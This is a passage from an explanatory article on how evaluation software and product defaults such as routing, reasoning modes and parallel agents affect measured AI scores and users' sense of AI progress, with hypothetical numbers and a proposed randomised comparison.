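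In a made-up example, a tester runs one model twice on a set of such puzzles. The model solves 60% with the neutral software the tester uses for every company's models, and 90% with software its developer built to manage the information the model receives.

Both results describe one model on one date, so the 30-point difference isn't progress over time. Neither score is wrong. The 60% score is the right one for comparing the model with another company's, while the 90% score is useful for judging what it can do with software built for it.

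The choice also changes how much better the new model looks than earlier ones. If an older model solved 30% of the puzzles with the neutral software, the new model leads by 30 points on that software. Comparing the older model's 30% with the new model's 90% would give a lead of 60 points, half of which comes from the harness.

ChatGPT users can encounter the same effect without running a benchmark. On 16 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro in ordinary chat, without changing its name, so that several agents could work on different parts of a task in parallel and use tools better. An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through steps and uses tools. A subscriber who found GPT-6 Pro more capable on 20 October than on 10 October could be right about the product, but that wouldn't show that the underlying model had improved.

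### Do people on free defaults rate AI progress lower?

People who use free defaults don't necessarily think less of AI progress than people who use the strongest settings. The Decoder came close to concluding that they do when it asserted, without data, that most users don't even know that different models with different abilities exist. Altman's figures from August 2025 showed that few people used reasoning on a given day, but not how many knew about it. A person can know about the reasoning model and still not want to wait for it.

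OpenAI's remark that free users preferred the standard chat experience doesn't answer the question either, because people can like quick replies and also believe that AI is advancing rapidly. Personal accounts from after GPT-5's launch are better evidence, since some writers compared the fast and thinking models directly and described different rates of progress. But those writers were enthusiasts who chose to publish their views, so we can infer little from them about the hundreds of millions of people who did not.

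A simple survey could easily mislead researchers about whether better models change people's views of AI progress. Suppose 60% of Plus subscribers and 40% of free users say that AI is improving quickly. The better model might have persuaded the subscribers, or they might equally have paid for Plus because they were already impressed. In the second case, the 20-point gap would exist even if both plans used the same model. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to Luna without extra thinking or to Sol at a high level, let them use it for their own questions for a few weeks, and ask about AI progress before and after.

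OpenAI came close to creating such a comparison on 11 December 2025, when it moved Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts to GPT-5.2 but removed automatic switching only from Free and Go. If OpenAI had asked both groups to rate AI progress in November and again in January, it could have compared how much each group's rating changed. In a hypothetical example, the average rating falls from 50 to 48 among free users and rises from 60 to 64 among Plus subscribers. The free users' change is then 6 points worse, and the loss of the router is one possible cause. Another is that OpenAI had aimed much of GPT-5.2 Thinking at spreadsheets, financial models and presentations, which subscribers may have been more likely to need.
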